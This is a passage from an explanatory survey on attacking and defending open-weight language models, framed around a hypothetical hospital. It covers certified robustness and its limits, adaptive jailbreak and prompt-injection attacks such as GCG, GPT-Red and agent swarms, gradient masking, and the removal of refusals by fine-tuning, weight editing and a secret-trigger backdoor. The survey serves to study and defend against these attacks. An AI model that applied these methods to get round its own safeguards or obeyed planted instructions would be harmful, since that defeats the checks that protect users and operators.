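In 2023, search programs struggled to find strings that both worked and had low perplexity, even when the programs took the perplexity check into account. Jain and colleagues warned that better search programs might change this. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents one that attacks the model and its defence as a single system. On Vicuna and two Llama models, it reduced the perplexity check to 0% robustness, meaning the defended model refused none of the 50 harmful requests. Other defences without randomness scored between 0%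 and 2%.

SmoothLLM refused 62% to 68% of the requests under the same attack. Chen and colleagues treat this as a loose upper limit on its true robustness, because random noise can keep a search from finding an attack that works.

### Certificates for language models in 2025 and 2026

Attacks can reveal a defence's weaknesses, while a certificate guarantees a minimum level of robustness. Chen and colleagues calculated certificates for safety detectors that classify many randomly altered copies of a prompt. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For one built on Llama 3, it covered 6.41, but only if all the changes fell within a reserved stretch at the end of the prompt. GCG strings are typically 20 tokens long, so these guarantees usually don't cover them.

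When a model accepts both pictures and text, certifying a filter against changes to each separately does not guarantee that it withstands changes to both at once. Suppose the hospital's portal lets patients send photographs, and the hospital certifies its filter in this way. In the worst case, a permitted change to the text might lower the share of "unsafe" votes from 90% to 60%, and a permitted change to the picture might do the same. The decision would survive either change alone, but the two together could overturn it.

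*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate certificates do not combine in general, and derives a joint one. The paper tests the joint certificate on memes whose text and picture are each harmless alone but hateful together. An older method, which votes over random fragments of both inputs, could not certify any of these memes.

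Another recent certificate contains a mathematical error. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes copies of the user's text, hides a random part of each from the model, and takes a vote. Let ρ be the chance that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. The theorem requires the winning side to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), which is stricter.

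The difference matters at the paper's recommended setting, where each copy shows 70% of the tokens. A single changed token then appears in 70% of the copies, and in the worst case all of their votes flip, which is enough to overturn any majority. The correct condition requires a lead of more than 140 percentage points, which is impossible, so the paper does not establish its reported average radius of more than 14 tokens. The defence may still stop many attacks in practice. In the paper's tests, it lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%.

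### A certificate covers g, and the download contains f

Cohen and colleagues' certificate still holds when the weights are public. Their proof covers every alteration within the radius, however the attacker found it, even for the worst possible base classifier f. Erase-and-check's guarantee follows from which texts the filter reads, so knowing the filter's weights doesn't help an attacker get around the guarantee. Smoothing needs random noise that the attacker can't predict, but a server can draw fresh noise after each input arrives.

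The guarantee therefore holds even if an outside attacker knows the model, the filter and the whole procedure. If the hospital runs a properly certified filter in front of its open-weight model, it gets the same guarantee as it would with a closed model.

The certificate gives no guarantee against an attacker-operator, because it applies to the smoothed classifier g and the download contains f. Running g requires code that makes the copies, alters them and counts the votes. If an attacker-operator leaves that code out and sends the request to f once, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that call. Skipping the defence also takes less computation, since SmoothLLM with ten copies requires the hospital to generate ten answers to each question instead of one.

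Developers can't solve this by training f to cope with noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images, and that training stays in the weights, but it is meant to make the vote more decisive, and there is no vote when f runs alone. Cheng and colleagues point out that their own method certifies nothing when the model reads every token of the prompt, which is how an attacker running the model would normally use it.

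They assume an attacker who has full access to the model but cannot change the template "enforced by the application interface". Such certificates are therefore meant for defending against outside attackers, not attackers who run the model themselves. Attackers who run the model usually don't need an adversarial string, because they can fine-tune the refusals away, "making adversarial attacks unnecessary", as Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023.

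### What the certificates leave out

Even against an outside attacker, the guarantees are narrow. Erase-and-check covers tokens added to a harmful request but not changes to the request itself. If the attacker rewords the request, none of the shortened versions will match the original, and the filter must detect the new wording. Certificates that count changed tokens cover some rewording, but a radius of two tokens helps little when a typical request has 16 tokens and the attacker can replace all of them.

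A limit on the size of the change made sense for images, where the attacker wants the picture to look the same to a person, but a jailbreak doesn't have to look like the original request. Kumar and colleagues note that the added string can be longer than the request, and Jain and colleagues note that the only real limit on its length is how much text the model can read. The defence may still work against changes larger than the certified radius, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

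A certificate guarantees that a decision will stay the same, even if the decision is wrong. Llama 2 missed 8% of harmful requests without any attack, and erase-and-check guarantees nothing for those. With Llama Guard 4 as the filter, the guarantee could not exceed that model's 69% recall on similar English text. If the filter classifies nearly all the noisy copies of a harmful prompt as safe, smoothing certifies that wrong answer with a large radius.

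## Attacks on someone else's system by people who know its weights

An outside attacker can use their own copy of the hospital's model to prepare an input before sending it. A certificate limits what this preparation can achieve, but most defences don't have one, so researchers have to attack them to find out how well they work.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Fine-tuning calculates how the loss L would change if each weight moved slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model can do the same calculation for the input x while leaving the weights alone. For an image classifier, the step is

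x ← x + η · ∂L/∂x

L measures how badly the model labels the picture, so each step makes a wrong label more likely. Without the weights, an attacker would have to estimate the slopes ∂L/∂x, called the gradient, by sending many slightly different pictures to the real system and comparing the answers.

Text can't be changed in small steps, so GCG, the search for adversarial strings described in the previous section, uses the gradient only to guess which tokens to replace. It then runs the model to see which replacement helps most. By the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), finding one 20-token string takes about 256,000 model calls. A hospital would notice that many messages from one patient, but an attacker who has the weights can make the calls at home, using only computing time and leaving the hospital no record of them.

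Rehearsing an attack helps even without the target's weights. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The model, GPT-Red, practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After trying many messages in the simulation, it sent the real agent one that appeared to come from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut an item's price to $0.50. People who attack a system built on an open-weight model can rehearse on the actual model.

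The gradient itself seems to matter less for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text, such as an email or web page, that a model will read while working for someone else. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. A search in which GPT-5 repeatedly rewrote the planted text after seeing the model's replies succeeded 45.2% of the time, without access to the weights.

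On two of the four task sets, Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient with random guesses. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the original about 25%. The random version still required the probability that the model would give the desired answer after each candidate string, which anyone with the weights can calculate exactly. The main benefits of having the weights may therefore be that attackers can practice privately without limit and score every attempt precisely.

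### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before the classifier processes the picture. The classifier's output then changes in jumps. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so a search that follows it can't make progress, even though pictures that fool the classifier still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. None had a certificate, but their designers all argued that they would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing it to 55%.

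They used a different method for each kind of masking. If the defence contains a step like rounding, the attacker runs the real step but treats it as smooth when calculating the slope. For a step g that changes the picture only slightly, this means using the classifier's gradient at g(x) and ignoring g itself. If the defence alters the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, because

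∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where t is the random alteration and E is the average. Some defences run such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker then restates the problem in other variables to avoid the chain. All of these methods involve calculating gradients through the model behind the defence, which is easy for someone who has its weights.

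Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking, such as gradient-free attacks doing better than gradient-based ones. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list misses some cases. They added that defences which inject random noise often owe most of their apparent robustness to masking.

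Attacks that don't use gradients can work better on language models than attacks that do, even when there is no defence, as they did in tests by Hofer and colleagues. Withstanding GCG, which uses gradients, is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. SmoothLLM, for example, did less well against attacks written in ordinary prose than against GCG.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs attacks for that defence and revises them after seeing how it responds. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences adaptively. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated inputs, scored the results and built on the best ones. The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote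 attacks by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
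| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model reading the text can still repeat a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice with different requests and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

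Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. In static tests, for example, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of cases that both human competitors and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one competitor succeeded in every case.

The percentages come from different tests, so they don't rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attackers a lot of computation and gave the search access to each classifier's confidence score, which a real service can hide. None of the twelve defences was a smoothing scheme with a certificate. The researchers used gradients only against RPO, but several of the other attacks relied on the model's token probabilities. An outside attacker can get both gradients and token probabilities from a copy of an open-weight model.

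Other adaptive tests also show that static ones are too optimistic, but the size of the gap varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, whose attacks got past each of the eight prompt injection defences they tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller effect. In its tests with Qwen3-4B, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that do well on one benchmark often fail on others.

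*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. The attacker was an AI system that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held up was a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Having the model's weights doesn't help an attacker find a weakness in ordinary code. However, the operator can search for a secret only because its exact text is known, and there is no such search for harmful advice in general.

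An operator can also limit what an agent may do, whatever its model outputs. For instance, the hospital could stop its agent from emailing anyone outside the hospital. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody yet knows whether automatic limits on actions can withstand a strong adaptive attack.

### Training the model against attacks

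Adversarial training includes attacks in the model's training, so it changes the weights instead of the input. For an image classifier, the goal is

min over w of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

For each picture, adversarial training searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the weights to make the loss on the changed picture as low as possible. An attacker who knows the weights can still follow the gradient, but this causes fewer mistakes, so the defense doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

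The two defences in the 2018 study that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training. Under attack, one still labelled 47% of images correctly and the other 15%. These figures apply to the kind of alteration used in training, and the defences gave limited protection against other kinds.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign also train models on attacks, but they failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues compare them with early defences for image models that used a fixed set of attacks in training. They argue that training on attacks gives meaningful robustness only if it keeps searching for new ones as the model changes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* adds that the training attacks need to use varied strategies.

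OpenAI built GPT-Red to supply such attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it alongside a varied group of defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting and finishing their task. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

One of GPT-Red's methods is to plant text that resembles the target model's own reasoning. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In an exercise that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. On other withheld attacks and tasks, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the time. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". Most of these tests used GPT-Red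 as the attacker, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that it missed.

Google DeepMind researchers tested several models with a different attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for planted text that would make a model use an unrelated tool. The action was usually harmless, so a model couldn't rely on recognizing harm. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents could make up to 320 attempts. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which each model held out was:

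| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Publishing their weights doesn't explain why Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek did badly, because the attackers didn't use those weights and the closed Gemini 3.6 Flash did just as badly. The attacker's ability mattered a great deal, as none of the three weaker Gemini models broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts.

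GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon are both closed, so these results don't show how well either model would resist an attacker who had its weights. A developer could train an open-weight model the same way, and every downloaded copy would have the added robustness. This would help the hospital against outside attackers, though an attacker running their own copy could try to remove it by fine-tuning. Developers of open models may have to build their own automated attackers, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and, according to Kurakin and colleagues, most research groups don't release theirs for fear of misuse.

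### What publishing a guard model gives away

Anyone can compute adversarial strings against a guard model whose weights are public, as Kumar and colleagues did against their DistilBERT filter.

A guard that reads only the main model's answers is harder to attack, because the attacker doesn't write those answers. *PRP* (2024) describes how an attacker can look for a string that makes the guard pass whatever follows it, then get the main model to start its answer with that string. If the guard is public, the attacker can look for the string on their own copy. If the guard is completely private, they may only be able to see how the whole system responds.

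Keeping a guard private may not help much if the service reveals its score for each input. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, but the adaptive search got past it over 90% of the time, as it did with the public Protect AI and PromptGuard. PIGuard, also public, did best of the four. The search had access to Model Armor's score and verdict, so the result doesn't show how well Model Armor would have done if the service had returned only a refusal.

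A company that has built its own guard loses little by keeping it private, but a hospital may have no guard unless somebody publishes one. The hospital can make attacks less reliable by fine-tuning the public guard on its own data, if attacks on the public version don't carry over to the fine-tuned one.

### What an operator can still keep secret

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well attacks carry over from a public model to private versions of it. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models in five ways. Their attacker had the public model but could not query the private versions. GCG strings computed on the public model succeeded against its private versions 9% to 40% of the time on average. GCG strings computed on the private weights succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Private fine-tuning therefore blocked roughly half to two-thirds of the GCG attacks that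 would otherwise have worked.

A better attack removed most of that protection. The attacker in Tan and colleagues' study fine-tuned several versions of the public model and observed which strings still worked on them. Those strings left a recognizable pattern in the public model's activations, so the attacker could search for new strings with the same pattern. The new strings succeeded 63% to 89% of the time against private versions that the attacker had never used. The attack still worked when the private model had been fine-tuned with LoRA, trained further on human feedback or stored at lower precision, and a perplexity check made no difference.

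The attacker doesn't always need to know which public model the hospital started from. Many strings computed on a different model still worked more than 60% of the time, although strings computed on the right model usually worked better. All eight models were fairly small and came from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Tan and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the operator, before fine-tuning, secretly reorders some of the model's internal units and rescales others without changing its answers. In tests on four of the models, this cut the attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. It is hard to see why the effect is so large. Reordering the units should not affect what the model learns from fine-tuning, so the protection would have to come from the rescaling. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the protected weights could approximately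 recover the secret change.

Attacks carry over less well to unrelated closed models. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AmpleGCG* (2024) had reported high success rates when it moved strings from open models to closed ones, so moving strings to closed models this way may have become harder. A hospital that runs a version of Qwen is more exposed to these attacks than one that uses GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

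Defenders can also keep the design of a defence secret. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without details of how MELON works and 95% of the time with them. Secrecy therefore stopped about one attack in five, but that benefit disappears once someone leaks the design or works it out.

An operator can also draw fresh random numbers for every input, as smoothing does. In the test by Chen and colleagues, SmoothLLM held up far better than defences without randomness. The drawback is that an attacker can send the same string again and get a new draw. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

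1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, 50 attempts give a 92% chance. Random draws therefore work best with a limit on the number of attempts.

In Kurakin and colleagues' results, a limit of 150 attempts would have reduced the number of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon failed from 34 to 13. It would have made almost no difference for the three open models, because they had already failed in at least 95 of the 100 scenarios by then. The limit applies only to attempts on the real server, and an attacker who has practised on a copy may need just one. Rate limits are more useful when the hospital's system differs from the public model in ways that the attacker can't reproduce.

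Hiding the model's reasoning helped in some of the same tests. Given 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in 92% of scenarios when the attacker could read Argon's reasoning and in all of them when it could not. For two older models, the difference was only two percentage points. An outside attacker can read an open-weight model's reasoning on their own copy, so the hospital would probably gain less from hiding it.

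None of these experiments had staff watching the logs, so they don't show how many attacks monitoring would stop. If an attack works the first time, logs can still preserve the message that worked, so the hospital can study it and block similar ones. OpenAI tries to find new attacks on its browsing agent before outsiders do, and lists its advantages as access to its models' weights, a deep understanding of its own defences, and computing power. A hospital with an open-weight model has the same access to the weights as its attackers and may have less computing power than some of them, so its main advantage is what it knows about its own system.

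## Refusal training and how fine-tuning removes it

Experiments since 2023 have shown that an attacker running their own copy of a model can remove the effects of refusal training with very little data or money. It takes so little because refusal training leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place.

### What refusal training changes

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. If that text covers poisons or burglary, the resulting base model can write about them, and it has not yet been trained to refuse. Developers then turn the base model into a chat model, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people have written, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates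 its own answers and is trained to produce more of the kinds that people prefer.

Neither stage has to remove any knowledge. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested how small a change is enough to make a model look safe. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each with about 7 billion weights. GPT-4 judged 69% of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Gemma's to be harmful. When the researchers forced each answer to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model write the rest, harmful answers fell to 2% for Llama 2 and 1% for Gemma, close to the rates for the finished chat versions.

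The base models had received no refusal training, but they had learned from ordinary text, in which people who start with an apology seldom go on to give instructions. A developer can therefore get a model to refuse just by making a few opening words more likely. The chat version of Llama 2 began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 97% of the time.

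### The first words of an answer

To find out where refusal training had acted, Qi and colleagues had the chat model and the base model read the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) is the chat model's probability for token i and q(i) is the base model's. If the chat model gives a 96% chance to a token that starts a refusal and the base model gives it 5%, D is about 2.7 if all other tokens are grouped together. When the two models assign the same probabilities, D is 0. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much higher for the first few tokens of the answer than for later ones.

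This matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first word) × p(rest, given the first word)

If training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first word from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely. But once the first word is in place, the rest is as likely as it was before training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

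They also suggest why refusal training affects little beyond the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. During RLHF, a model that already opens with refusals almost never generates a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one.

An attacker who runs the model can write the opening of its answer, and so skip the part that refusal training changed. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Attackers who don't run the model can exploit the same weakness with GCG, which usually searches only for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely and relies on the model to continue from there.

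Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this by training Llama 2 further on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57%, and the GCG attack's success rate fell from 37% to 18%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's refusals, although it did less damage in several cases.

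*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The paper finds that the differences between the trained model and an untrained one are spread across the assessment and peak near the decision. An attacker running the model could presumably write the decision too, just as they can write the opening of an ordinary answer. The paper also describes shallow alignment as a known property of current models, but the 2024 work it cites for this tested two small models from before models that reason at length before answering became common.

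### A direction that controls refusal

Refusal also seems to have a simple representation inside the model. Researchers can treat a token's activations at a layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that corresponds to refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers erased that direction from the activations. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, a Gemma model asked about the health benefits of yoga replied that such information could be dangerous.

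Editing the weights makes the erasure permanent. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. The "abliterated" models that people now share online are based on this finding.

The edit had little effect on most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on a broad knowledge test went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and on school mathematics from 91.2% to 90.8%. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and other models' scores fell too. Arditi and colleagues think this may be because the test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

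Some models' apparent resistance to the edit depended on their system prompts. In a test with 159 harmful requests, using each model's default system prompt, the edit succeeded 78% of the time on Qwen 72B but only 4% of the time on Llama 2 70B, whose prompt contained explicit safety instructions. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 complied 63% of the time. An attacker running the model decides whether to use a system prompt, so the 63% figure is a better measure of how much protection refusal training alone provides.

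Later research has found that describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind has its own direction, and erasing directions leaves some components of refusal in place. But the kinds share a core, and steering a model along any of their directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An attacker may therefore have more components to remove, but a single edit already removes most refusal.

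*Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found one direction in a model's activations for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses. Under some jailbreaks, the activations still marked a request as harmful while the model complied. This is consistent with the view that refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge without removing that knowledge.

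The refusal direction may also explain why some input attacks work. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that a GCG-style string suppressed the direction so much that the activations for a harmful request closely resembled those for a harmless one. They studied only one string on one model. If the result holds more generally, the outside attacker's string and the operator's edit act on the same mechanism, but the operator has to make the edit only once for all requests.

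### Fine-tuning attacks since 2023

Most early attacks on refusal training used ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that weren't in the examples. A small set of harmful examples had the same effect on Llama 2.

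The researchers also showed that a company can't rely on inspecting the training data. Ten examples with no toxic content, designed only to make obedience the model's first priority, removed most refusals from both models. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore has to test the finished model as well as the data. When attackers train their own copy of an open-weight model, nobody checks the data or the finished model.

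*Shadow Alignment* (2023) reports how fine-tuning on different numbers of harmful examples affected the 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained in five rounds on about 100,000 examples. Before the attack, the model violated safety rules on none of 200 test requests. After fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples, it violated them on 93% of the requests. Fine-tuning on 100, about a thousandth as many as Meta had used, reversed the effect of Meta's training and raised the rate to 99.5%. The model's helpfulness on other tasks did not drop significantly.

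The same method worked on a much larger model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained a low-rank adapter for the largest Llama 2 model, using a single graphics processor and less than $200. The altered model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its scores on general tasks.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk about his research at the Center for AI Safety, Mazeika (2024) said that Llama 2's safeguards were quite robust against attacks through the input, but that a couple of fine-tuning steps could remove them. He thought somebody had done this within a week of the model's release. A developer that tests only with jailbreaks could therefore conclude that its model is well protected when it has almost no tamper resistance.

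Shallow alignment helps explain why so few examples are enough. When a chat model is fine-tuned on a harmful answer, it at first gives the opening words a very low probability, so the loss on those words is high. Qi and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss, which sets the size of each update, was also largest on those words. The first updates therefore act mostly on the words that refusal training had changed. In their test on Llama 2, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two updates, 76% after four and 88% after six. Fine-tuning did not have to teach the model to write the rest of each answer.

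More recent attacks combine fine-tuning with jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to comply with jailbreak prompts. The method worked on open-weight models and, through fine-tuning services, on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The resulting models gave detailed answers to harmful requests, whereas some earlier attacks had removed only part of the safeguards or made the answers worse. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts alone also worked better when used in fine-tuning, and newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

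In 2026, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques and also removed them altogether. The model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the same research, puts the cost of removal at about $1,200. That is far more than the $5 a weight edit cost in 2024, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

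These studies used different models, requests and judges, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which attacks are more effective. TamperBench, a later benchmark, runs the same attacks on many models to make results comparable.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of harmless instructions made both models less safe, though by less than a deliberate attack did. They suggest that a model may partly forget its refusal training while learning something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. They give the example of a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor and relies on its original safeguards without checking whether they still work.

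Qi and colleagues (2024) measured how much refusal behavior chat models lost when fine-tuned on three ordinary tasks. They also tested a modified training rule that limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 2, ordinary training | Llama 2, first tokens protected | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, first tokens protected |
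|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The risk from fine-tuning depends on the model and the task. Learning to summarize chats made Llama 2 about fifteen times as likely to answer harmfully but barely affected Gemma. A hospital that trains a model to write discharge letters can't tell in advance how much the training will increase this risk, so it has to test the model again afterwards. If it doesn't, outside attackers may face a model with weaker safeguards than the one the developer tested.

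Protecting the first tokens prevented most of the loss and usually had little effect on how well the model learned its task. The largest drop in performance was in mathematics, where Llama 2 reached 37% accuracy with the protection and 42% without it.

The rule also worked against deliberate attacks. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered harmfully 4.6% of the time with the rule and 89% of the time without it. But the rule is part of the training program, so it protects a model only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose it on customers, and a hospital can adopt it, but an attacker who runs the model themselves will train without it.

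Testing for refusals doesn't always reveal tampering. In another attack in the same paper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to keep refusing harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger. The model answered 8% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91% with it. An operator who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger could run a standard safety test and find little wrong.

### Whether larger models lose more

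In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They released software for removing safeguards and testing the results, and applied it to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They tested knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and found that the difference grew with model size.

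This does not necessarily mean that refusals are easier to remove from large models. Let K be the share of dangerous questions that a model can answer correctly, and r the share that it refuses. If refusals fall equally on questions it can and can't answer, the model gives correct answers to K(1 − r) of the questions with its safeguards and K without them. The gap is

K − K(1 − r) = K × r

Suppose a small model can answer 30% of the questions and a large one 70%, and both refuse 95% of them. Removing the refusals raises the small model's correct answers from 1.5% to 30% and the large model's from 3.5% to 70%. The increase is 28.5 points for the small model and 66.5 for the large one, even though their refusal training is equally strong and equally easy to remove.

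Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by editing models' weights, and model size had no consistent effect on how often this worked. Without system prompts, the edit succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights and 79% of the time on the 72 billion version. For Llama 2, the success rate was 80% on the smallest model, 61% on the middle one and 63% on the largest. Removing refusals seems to matter more in larger models mainly because they have more knowledge that they would otherwise withhold.

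The same calculation applies as models of a fixed size improve. If developers keep refusal rates at 95% while K rises every year, the models look almost equally safe in ordinary tests, but attackers gain more each year by removing the refusals.

### Altered models online

Models already altered to remove refusals are easy to find. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 on Hugging Face in July 2026, with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and many were still there in November. The figure counts uploads, so it doesn't show how many people use the models or how often each one still refuses. One developer reports that an altered version of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

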